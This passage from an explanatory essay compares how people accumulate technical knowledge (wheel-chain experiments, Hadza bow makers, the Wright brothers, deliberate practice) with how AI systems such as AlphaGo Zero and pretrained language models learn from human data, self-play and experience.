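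On their last attempt, the first students in the chains built wheels that took about 29 seconds to roll a meter. The fifth students' wheels took about 25 seconds, and the best possible time was about 23. The students then looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5.

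The students had some understanding of the wheel from the start, but it didn't grow along the chain. They gave more correct answers than the 3.3 expected from guessing. They also tended to put the center of mass either at the axle or above and downhill of it, and seldom where it would make the wheel roll the wrong way. Derex's statement in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "they had no clue about why it works" is therefore an exaggeration.

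The experiment doesn't show that a chain of people does better than one persistent person, because nobody in it made 25 attempts alone. In Fay's experiment with paper planes, students who worked alone did about as well as the best chains.

### Passing on a theory

In another 14 chains, each student could also give the next student a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding still barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than those who had inherited only wheels.

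Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 learned only that the weights should be near the axle, 17 learned only about the center of mass, six learned about both, and 18 learned nothing relevant.

Students who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They were better than students without a theory at predicting the effect of moving weights in or out, but worse at predicting the effect of an off-center wheel. Students who had read about the center of mass built lopsided wheels and had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

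The theories seem to have affected what students learned by limiting what they tried, as the lesson did in Bonawitz's toy study. Some students without a theory happened to build only balanced wheels, and they too understood the placement of the weights better than the center of mass.

This is a small example of the problem Sutton sees in starting from human knowledge, but it didn't make the wheels any slower. Derex and his colleagues suggest this is because only two principles mattered, so what students gained on one made up for what they lost on the other. They expect a one-sided theory to do more harm when a device depends on many things, as a bow does. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

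### Technical reasoning

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists at the University of Lyon, give individual understanding a much larger role. In *The elephant in the room* (2019), they argue that cumulative technology comes from technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects.

A woman who has often cut tomatoes with a knife has learned that something hard, sharp and thin will go through something softer and thicker, though she might struggle to put this into words. When she needs to cut a plank, she looks for a tool hard and sharp enough for wood, imagines it moving through the plank, and picks up a saw. If the saw sticks, she imagines another angle and tries that. Osiurak and Reynaud think she uses the same ability when she watches a carpenter, because it helps her see which parts of his work matter. On their view, copying and inventing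 both depend on technical reasoning, and other people speed up the process by giving her more to reason about.

They accept Boyd's claim that nobody is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in a given place, but add that everyone is clever enough to learn each piece of it. The case of Burke and Wills is not evidence against this, because they had to learn many pieces in a few weeks.

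Some of their evidence comes from patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Those who have trouble using familiar tools tend to have trouble with unfamiliar ones too, and both problems are associated with damage to the same small area. This area is also active when healthy people watch someone use a tool. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach* extends this result to watching people make tools or teach toolmaking. So people probably reason about tools while they watch, but brain scans can't show whether technology would stop improving if they didn't.

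Osiurak and Reynaud's group has also run chains of ten people who made paper planes or wire towers. Some learners watched other members of their chain, and others got spoken advice. In both cases, the learners' scores on a separate test of technical reasoning were the best predictor of how well the chain did, ahead of their ability to work out what other people were thinking. This is good evidence that reasoning helps, but weaker evidence that it is what makes improvements accumulate, because people who understand wire would build taller towers even with nobody to learn from.

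### Repeating the wheel experiment

The wheel results seemed to contradict this account. Osiurak and Reynaud reply that technical reasoning can guide people even when their beliefs are partly false. Boyd and his colleagues had imagined a boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. He copies its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, although only the plaiting makes a difference. They took this as a sign that people don't understand what they copy. Osiurak and Reynaud think it shows only that the boy's understanding is incomplete. They also point out that the students with the wheel didn't choose positions at random.

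This reply is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test. If mistaken beliefs also count as technical reasoning, a low score on a test of understanding can't be evidence against the hypothesis.

They also found a possible flaw in the test, as one of the group recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. "No difference" was never the right answer. A student who understood the wheel perfectly but expected the three answers to come up equally often would choose "no difference" about a third of the time and score only about 6.7 out of 10.

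The group built their own wheel and wrote two new tests. Each test had 24 questions with four possible answers, none of them "no difference". They also tested a control group who had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding improved along the chain as the wheels got faster. In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors, but both performance and understanding improved over the generations. The group concludes that people reconstruct what they haven't been told, and so converge on good solutions.

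The flaw in the original test can't easily explain its result, because the students averaged about 4.5 and could still have improved even with a ceiling of 6.7. A third version of the experiment also makes this explanation less likely. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 90 people in Gothenburg, in 18 chains, that kept the original ten pairs of wheels but removed the "no difference" option. Scores rose only slightly along the chain and were unrelated to the speed of people's wheels. The new questions in Lyon may therefore have mattered more than removing that option.

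Högberg and colleagues also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels tended to write better ones. The team concludes that the paired-wheels test measured the wrong thing, because people had practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. But everyone after the first person had read a predecessor's theory, so a good theory could be partly copied. Wheel speed and theory quality could also have improved together along the chain without either causing the other.

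All three experiments tested whether understanding grows as a device improves. People may use what they already understand throughout, even if that understanding doesn't grow. To measure how much reasoning contributes to the improvement, researchers need to compare people with learners who can't reason.

### People and bots

Derex and Boyd had already made such a comparison in 2015, in their experiment with virtual objects. Players had 45 minutes to build a totem pole on a computer. They started with six materials and could combine up to four at a time, including repeats, which allowed 209 combinations. Most produced nothing, but some made a new item that players could use in later combinations. Four new items raised the number of possible combinations to 1,000. Even the simplest log for a totem pole took at least eight discoveries.

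Some players worked alone, while others worked in groups of six and could see how the rest had made their items. Bots also tried combinations at random, alone or in groups. The table shows average scores.

| Players | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| People | 181 | 1,461 |
| Bots | 51 | 99 |

People working alone did better than bots that could learn from each other, which suggests that reasoning helped more in this game than access to other players' random discoveries. But only 18% of people working alone managed to build a totem pole, compared with 87% of those in groups. The best of the 60 people who worked alone scored 1,250, and 70% of people in groups matched or beat that score.

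Reasoning and working in a group also seemed to strengthen each other's effects. Compared with lone bots, people working alone scored about 3.5 times as much, and bots in groups scored about 1.9 times as much. If these two advantages had multiplied, people in groups would have averaged about 350 points, but they averaged four times that. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which gave few points to anyone who didn't finish a totem pole.

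The advantage of reasoning showed from the start. On their first move, the 60 people who played alone tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations. All 20 failed, but people had evidently guessed which materials might go together. The share of their attempts that worked rose as they played.

Derex and Boyd acknowledge that the game suited human intuition, and they expect reasoning to help less with something as hard to understand as building a kayak. The students had also grown up with some of the tools to be discovered in the game, such as axes. Some of their apparent reasoning may have been knowledge inherited from other people.

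In another set of groups, players could see what others had made but not how. They averaged 654, and none of them beat the best lone player. They had to work out each method from the finished item, which is a form of emulation. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which people made baskets, suggests that reasoning can be enough to reconstruct a simple object this way, but is less likely to work the harder it is to see how an object was made.

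### What Hadza bow makers know

Unlike laboratory students, who have little experience with the devices they are trying to improve, Hadza bow makers in Tanzania have a lot of experience with bows. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three start making their own by copying their elders.

Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and, with Boyd, studied what the hunters knew about their bows. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes their interviews with 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked each man how a small change would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the bow. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to pull, or if the gap between the string and the bow were wider.

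A simple formula for arrow speed gives the answers to these two questions. If the force needed to pull the string rises steadily to *F*, the string pushes the arrow over a distance *x*, the arrow has mass *m*, and a share *e* of the bow's energy reaches it, the arrow's speed is

√(*eFx*/*m*).

A stronger pull raises *F*, so the arrow flies faster. A wider gap shortens *x*, which usually makes it slower.

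The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than any attempt to make the bow perform better. No bow makers stood out as knowing much more than the rest, and older men did no better than younger ones.

Using a tool for longer did not seem to improve people's understanding of it, since there was no difference with age. This may be because a man who always leaves the customary gap between string and bow never sees what happens with a different one. Similarly, the students who built only balanced wheels never saw how unbalanced ones performed. Osiurak and Reynaud could also object that much technical knowledge is hard to put into words, so a man might choose the right piece of wood by feel and still give the wrong answer in an interview.

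The bow makers produce excellent weapons with a partial understanding of how they work. Harris concludes that the two theories don't exclude each other, because some features of the bow seem to depend on makers knowing what those features do.

### Guiding changes and sorting results

Both sides accept that people copy and that they change what they copy. Derex and his colleagues even write that reasoning "certainly" contributes to sophisticated technology. The two sides disagree about how much of the improvement comes from people choosing good changes to try, and how much from people trying all sorts of changes and later copying the ones that worked. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, favors the second explanation and concludes that technology can improve as long as people selectively copy successful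 solutions.

Suppose one possible change in 100 would improve a bow. A man who picks changes blindly will need 100 tries, on average, to find an improvement. Now suppose he understands bows well enough to reject 90% of the bad ideas without trying them, although he also wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones. The share of his attempts that succeed is then

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.075,

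or about one in 13. His understanding is far from perfect, but it saves him most of the work. He still has to shoot with the new bow to find out whether he was right, and he will miss the good ideas he rejected unless someone with different beliefs, or someone who makes a lucky mistake, tries them.

The evidence from both the bots and the wheel suggests that people choose changes better than at random, but are wrong so often that they need to see the results to know which changes to keep.

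Understanding probably matters more when a small change to an existing tool isn't enough. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of the spear-thrower and the bow. Both work by leverage, but a bow also stores energy in bent wood, so nobody could arrive at a bow just by adjusting the length of a spear-thrower. Somebody had to notice that bent wood springs back and find a use for it, though the discovery may have begun by accident. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, knowing why a technique works also helps when circumstances change. A bow maker who runs out of his usual wood can choose a substitute more sensibly if he knows what the wood was for.

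The two accounts differ on who learns from experience. If people mostly make blind changes and copy the successful ones, the trial and error happens across the whole population. One hunter tries a change, others see that it works, and their copies preserve it after he dies. A bow can therefore reflect centuries of trial and error, more than any one maker experienced. Patel compared this process to reinforcement learning. If understanding guides most changes, individuals do more of the learning. They predict what a change will do and use the result to correct their beliefs, which is closer to how Sutton thinks intelligence works.

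Both accounts still require people to see how well things work in practice. The students in Lille could inherit a good wheel or a bad theory, but they learned which wheels were fast by watching them roll.

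## How experts come to surpass what they were taught

The students with the wheel could test a design in about half a minute. Wilbur and Orville Wright had to build a whole glider to test their ideas about wings, and one of the numbers they had inherited was badly wrong.

### The Wright brothers' wings

The brothers designed their gliders of 1900 and 1901 with an established formula, which *The Wright Story* gives as

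lift = *C* × *K* × *S* × *V*².

*S* is the area of the wing and *V* the speed of the air. *K* is a constant for air pressure, and *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The brothers took *C* from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had measured the lift of curved wings and flown gliders. Like him, they used 0.005 for *K*, a value engineers credited to John Smeaton, who studied windmills in the eighteenth century.

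By this formula, the 1901 glider should have lifted its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, with its wings at 5 degrees. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself in that wind, even at a much steeper angle. In flight, it produced about a third of the predicted lift.

From their own flights, the brothers worked out that *K* was closer to 0.0033 (the modern value is 0.00326). Correcting *K* lowered the predicted lift by only a third, but their gliders' lift had fallen two-thirds short of the prediction, so they suspected Lilienthal's tables too. At one glider a year, they might have needed several lifetimes to find a good wing, so in the fall of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, with one instrument to measure lift and another to compare lift with drag. *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel* reports that they tried over 200 small wing shapes that winter and studied about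 45 of them closely.

The Wright brothers were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. But he had measured one wing shape, and they had applied his numbers to another. They also found a more efficient wing curve than his, and their 1902 glider flew much better than their earlier ones.

The brothers inherited the formula, the idea of a curved wing and a good table. They had to work out for themselves the right constant, how lift changes with a wing's shape, and which shape was best. The formula helped them even when its prediction was wrong, because without a prediction they would have known only that their glider performed poorly, not that a number was wrong.

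### Practice that a teacher designs

Most experts spend years learning what others already know before they can correct any of it. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued that the best performers differ from the rest mainly in how much deliberate practice they have done. By this they meant activities designed specifically to improve performance, so playing a favorite piece for fun doesn't count. The learner concentrates fully on a task slightly too hard for her, finds out right away how she did, and tries again. A teacher usually chooses the task. At a music academy in Berlin, the best violin students had practiced alone for about 7,400 hours by age 18, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for those training to be music teachers.

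Chess players can do something similar without a teacher. They study a published game between masters, guessing each move before looking at what the master played. This is supervised learning, which Sutton said is not how people learn, though players do it only after they have learned how to play.

*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 157 results from over 11,000 people. The table shows how much of the variation in performance was associated with how much people had practiced.

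| Field | Variance explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 0.51 |
| Music | 21% | 0.46 |
| Sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| Education | 4% | 0.20 |
| Professions | Under 1% | Under 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.51 means that a player who has practiced one standard deviation more than average will typically be about half a standard deviation better. That is a strong relationship, but it leaves much of the difference in skill between players unexplained. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that some chess masters had practiced for about 3,000 hours and others for more than 23,000. People have to remember how much they practiced years ago, and their errors probably make the correlation look weaker than it is, but Macnamara and her colleagues (2016) say that reasonable allowances for this don't change the conclusion.

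Ericsson (2016) objected that a later analysis of sports, which used the same procedure, left out two estimates in which individual training with a coach correlated 0.87 and 0.92 with how good the athletes were. He also said that 9 of the 52 estimates it included weren't purely about practice. His objections are reasonable if only coached, individual training counts as deliberate practice. But his two estimates compare separate groups of better and worse athletes, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) also complain in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that Ericsson has not kept to one definition, which makes his theory hard to test.

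Neither side's numbers measure how much of a skill comes from practice. If every violinist had practiced for 10,000 hours, the amount of practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even though none of them could play without it. Deliberate practice also doesn't fully explain how students surpass their teachers, because a teacher can't design an exercise for a skill that nobody has yet. To develop such a skill, a student has to learn from her own results.

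### When results make good teachers

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments are often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. Her confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is right. For it to be reliable, the environment has to be regular enough to predict, and she needs a chance to learn its regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

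According to one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Because his predictions kept coming true, experience only made him more confident.

Consistent with this account, Macnamara and her colleagues found that practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

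Board games are highly regular, and every game ends in a clear result. But a player who loses after making a hundred moves may not know which one was the mistake, so tradition and authority can still influence how players judge moves.

### Four centuries of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more territory than the other. *Shinfuseki* (Rapley, 2025) describes how Japan's government supported four families of professional players from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. Over the centuries, players built up proverbs, books and standard sequences of opening moves.

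In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games between people since 1600. He notes that players tend to choose moves that are already popular, but also listen to famous players. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticized an eighth move in one opening. The move had been gaining popularity and had a respectable record of wins, but professionals soon stopped playing it.

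Go Seigen had himself broken with tradition at 19. In the summer of 1933, he and his 24-year-old rival Kitani Minoru worked out a new style of opening at an inn in the mountains. They tried it in a tournament that autumn, and within two months many other professionals were playing it too. Rapley searched old game records and found that other players had already experimented with similar ideas. He thinks the players' new sense of freedom to experiment mattered more than any particular move.

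### From human games to none

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's designers first trained a network to imitate people. The network learned from 30 million positions in games played on an online server until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. The designers then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and learn from who won. The copy soon beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

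Yet the imitator worked better in the full program, which looks ahead by exploring the moves its network suggests. Silver and his colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, its network estimates a probability *p* for each move and a value *v* for how the game will end. The program then explores 1,600 continuations, and the amount of attention each move receives in this search gives an improved set of probabilities, *π*. When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

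(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum is over all possible moves. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.) Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, but the search favors it 60% of the time. Training raises the 10% towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

The part with *p* and *π* has the same form as the formula for pretraining. If *π* is 1 for the move a human chose and 0 for every other move, this part becomes ordinary imitation learning, which is how the researchers trained a comparison network. So AlphaGo Zero also learns by copying, but it copies the results of its own search.

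The self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, passed the comparison network within a day, though it remained worse at predicting human moves. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. This win is limited evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two improvements in the network's design each added about 600 Elo rating points, and a lead of 1,200 points is enough to win about 999 games in 1,000.

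A fairer opponent was AlphaGo Master, which had the same kind of network and learning method but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, beat it 89–11. These results show that a program can start from human games and become far better than any human, and that another can do better still without them. The match doesn't isolate the effect of human games, though, because Master also used hand-designed features.

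AlphaGo Zero needed much more practice than a human expert gets. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days, about 27 times the 180,000 that a person would play at ten games a day for 50 years.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later came to prefer new variations. So human players had found much that was good but had missed some things. The program also learned in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", a way of capturing stones in a long zigzag across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

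In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, its Japanese relative. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized processors generating its practice games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It also independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most.

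*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that AlphaZero's choice of first moves developed in the opposite direction from that of human players. Five centuries ago, nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players only gradually took up other first moves. AlphaZero began by treating all first moves equally and then narrowed them down, much like the search Gopnik describes, which starts broad and becomes more focused.

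### Human players after AlphaGo

After losing, Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured what happened when professionals studied it. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The further a move's chance of winning fell below that of KataGo's choice, the lower its grade.

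The quality of play in Go changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. These results could miss earlier progress because the researchers adjusted for who was playing, which would hide any improvement that came from each generation starting out stronger rather than from individual players getting better. But the adjustment also makes the later rise more convincing, since it can't come just from better players replacing worse ones.

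The researchers also identified the first move in each game that departed from every recorded sequence. Their estimates imply the following average differences in quality, in percentage points of the chance of winning.

| Period | Familiar moves | First new move of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | 0 (baseline) | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, when Go players tried a new move, it was usually slightly worse than the familiar ones. Afterwards, new moves were almost as good as familiar ones, and players made them earlier in the game.

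Memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21, so players couldn't have memorized answers to those positions. They may still have learned general principles from the programs. An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that seeing a program's reasoning helped players improve. With such a program, a player can try her own idea and see at once how much it changes her chance of winning, instead of waiting for the end of the game and guessing which move lost it.

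Playing style changed less than quality did. Beheim looked at only the first two moves of each game and found that AI disrupted them modestly and briefly. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. They found that this dependence has grown in professional games, but the trend began after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals.

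Learning from the same excellent teacher may also make players more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that chess players with more experience of AI feedback used less varied openings as a group. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups lost variety in the same way when everyone copied the best recipe.

Researchers have also tried to teach people the ideas behind a program's moves. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ideas uncommon in human chess, and found positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. All four improved. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the puzzles. But if the result holds up, even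 the best players in the world can still learn from the examples of a stronger player, human or machine.

### Why Go suits learning from scratch

Silver can reasonably cite these programs in support of learning from experience, but they also support Patel's point that starting from human knowledge needn't hold a program back. Inherited knowledge limits learners only if they can't test it or won't depart from it.

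AlphaGo Zero could do without inherited knowledge partly because Go is easy to practice. Its designers gave it the exact rules, so it could work out the consequences of any move without error. Each game was quick, losing did no harm, and the rules always determined a winner. A young seal hunter, by contrast, can't calculate what a seal will do. He may wait hours for one attempt, and his family goes hungry if he fails too often. In lawmaking, a beginner would learn little even from five million attempts at writing a fair law if nobody could agree on which ones had succeeded.

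The Wright brothers made their problem more like Go by using a wind tunnel, which let them test 200 wing shapes in one winter and get a measurement for each. At one glider a year, those tests would have taken 200 years. They still had to build a full-size glider to find out whether the measurements held in the open air. AlphaGo Zero could skip that step because its practice games were real games of Go.

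## How learning from people differs from training on text

Few activities are as easy to practice as Go, so developers of more general AI systems start with human writing. Children also start by learning from people, but growing up among people is very different from training on documents.

### What a child gets from other people

Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. The token count comes from Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A child in a talkative family who hears 30,000 words a day would hear about 200 million by the time she is 18. At that rate, she would need about a million years to hear as many words as were in Llama 3's training data.

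A child evidently gets more from each sentence than a language model does. When her mother says "careful, it's hot", she can see the pan and her mother's outstretched hand, hear the alarm in her mother's voice, and perhaps remember touching something hot before. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* reports that gesture and a sense of what speakers mean help children build up their grammar from the first two years of life. A child can also influence what her mother says next by replying, whereas a model in pretraining has no influence over the next sentence it receives.

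According to Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, children also tend to copy what someone meant to do and leave out apparent accidents, although they keep many steps that do nothing. Pretraining makes no exception for accidents, so if a writer mistyped a word, training makes that typo a little more probable. But writing can give reasons that no demonstration shows. A chemistry book explains why people leach bitter manioc, while a girl who learns from her mother may never find out, because her mother may not know.

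A child can decide whom to believe, but pretraining gives a model no reason to prefer the truth. Suppose 70% of the documents that begin a certain sentence end it with a popular mistake, and 30% end it correctly. If the model gives the mistake a probability of *q*, the average loss that training tries to reduce is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. If the mistake is common in forum posts and rare in textbooks, a model that can tell the two apart will predict better, so pretraining does encourage it to keep track of what kind of writer it is reading. It then matches each writer without favoring the one who is right. Developers have to do that afterwards, partly by paying people to rate the model's answers.

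A child also keeps learning from conversations. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, complained to Patel that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. People who read a book think it over and argue about it with friends. Developers could train a model on its own reflections about a chapter, but Karpathy says that ten such reflections come out nearly the same and that training on them makes the model worse.

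Some knowledge never gets into text. A Hadza bow maker may choose the right piece of wood by feel, and when an uncle corrects the position of a boy's elbow, nobody writes it down. Shalizi (2025), a statistician, points out that culture always passes between minds in some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. The boy can't read his uncle's mind any more than a model can, but he can learn from more than words. Models that also train on video get some of what he sees, though video doesn't record how hard the bow maker pressed.

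### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy responded to the Sutton interview in a blog post, "Animals vs Ghosts", which MarketNews reposted. He agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn the way a model does in pretraining. They observe demonstrations, but nobody "teleoperates" them. Engineers can steer a robot arm by remote control and record the commands, which gives the robot the right action to learn for each situation. Nobody can do this to a young chimpanzee. Even when a father guides his daughter's hand as she holds a pencil, she feels the movement but doesn't receive the commands her own muscles would need.

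Karpathy defends pretraining because a machine needs some abilities before it can start learning from rewards. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, too soon to have learned how by trial and error, because evolution has built in most of the ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a model its starting abilities by training it on an enormous number of documents. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution". He calls the resulting models ghosts, because they imitate people and have a different kind of intelligence from animals.

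Patel objected that evolution and pretraining pass on different things. A model's weights are in effect its brain, but no animal inherits a finished brain. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about six billion bits. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify each connection, so Patel thinks evolution mostly gave us an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself.

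Karpathy largely accepted this, but he thinks models learn both facts and general ways of solving problems during pretraining. He would like to keep the problem-solving ability and remove much of the factual knowledge, because he thinks models rely too much on what they remember and do badly at anything that isn't on the internet.

A small genome can still carry some knowledge, such as a wariness of snakes, without describing every snake. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, argues that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, and that children learn languages easily partly because of their DNA. Newborn zebras' ability to run is evidence for his view, as is the return of finches' songs to normal over a few generations.

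Mowshowitz also rejects Karpathy's view that people use reinforcement learning for physical skills, such as throwing, but hardly at all for problem-solving. He says he predicts people's behavior, including his own, better when he assumes they use it for problem-solving too. That isn't much evidence, but Karpathy didn't offer much for his view either.

### Inheritance as a third source

Genetic inheritance is a third source of ability, besides learning from experience and imitating people. A newborn zebra inherits its ability to run rather than learning it from its own experience or its mother's example. Natural selection produced that ability through a kind of trial and error over the lives of the zebra's ancestors.

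This weakens Sutton's appeal to squirrels, since a squirrel doesn't learn from nothing. A machine that starts without human text needs something to replace what a squirrel inherits. Engineers could design that replacement, as they designed the walking program for the soccer robots, or the machine could acquire it through long training. Either might work, but squirrels are not evidence that a machine could learn without such a replacement.

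Pretraining is also an odd substitute for evolution because it uses text, which records what people learned during their lives. Genes don't record such learning, and Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that it is lost when a generation of animals dies. In this respect, pretraining is more like culture than like evolution.

Nobody can work out how much of a person's ability comes from her genes and how much comes from other people. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik describes a genetic disorder that leaves babies unable to process a substance in ordinary food and so causes severe intellectual disability. The disability depends entirely on the gene, yet a change of diet prevents it.

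### What models learn from prediction and reward

Sutton said that language models predict what a person would say and not what will happen, but people often write about what happens. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "She left the ice cube on the hot stove, and a minute later there was only". It will do better if its weights represent what heat does to ice. It might have memorized a similar sentence, but it can't have memorized one for every object and accident.

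Tests of early models gave this argument some support. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 82% of questions about the effects of intervening in a situation. This suggests that a model can learn something about cause and effect without acting. But GPT-4 correctly answered only 64% of all the causal questions in the study, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

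A model can also learn during a conversation, without any change to its weights. If a user gives it several pairs of numbers that follow a rule, it can often apply the rule to a new number. Karpathy described research suggesting that networks trained on this kind of task internally carry out something like the usual training procedure. He compared what a model retains from pretraining to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the text of the current conversation to working memory.

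Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights can store about 0.07 bits per token of training text, but uses about 320 kilobytes of memory for each token of a conversation, 35 million times as much. That ratio overstates how much the model learns from the conversation. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes must hold the results of the model's own processing. Still, the difference helps explain why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter a user has just pasted in, but often gives only a rough account of one it read in training. What the model learned from a conversation is lost unless someone saves the conversation.

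Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, so a finished model has also learned from the results of its own attempts. Karpathy's early work at OpenAI suggests why pretraining comes first. Around ten years ago he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, almost never earned a reward, and so learned almost nothing. Developers now build such agents on language models, and Karpathy thinks his project came too early because it didn't have one to start from.

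But copying experts isn't enough for these agents. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of its steps has only a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without one, and it can't learn how to recover from mistakes by copying experts who made none. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents try their own actions at points along an expert's route through a task, such as booking a flight online. One method then trained the agent to predict what it would see after each action, such as an error message about an invalid date. Another had it compare its own choice with the expert's and explain why the expert's was better.

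Neither method used rewards, but both did better than plain imitation in eight different environments, and sometimes matched or beat it with half the expert data or less. The agents also ended up stronger when reinforcement learning followed. The first method uses the same formula as pretraining, −log *p* for each token, but the tokens now describe consequences of the agent's own actions. The agent still learns by predicting text, but one of Sutton's objections no longer applies. All the agents were pretrained models, though, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without human text.

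### Models as cultural technologies

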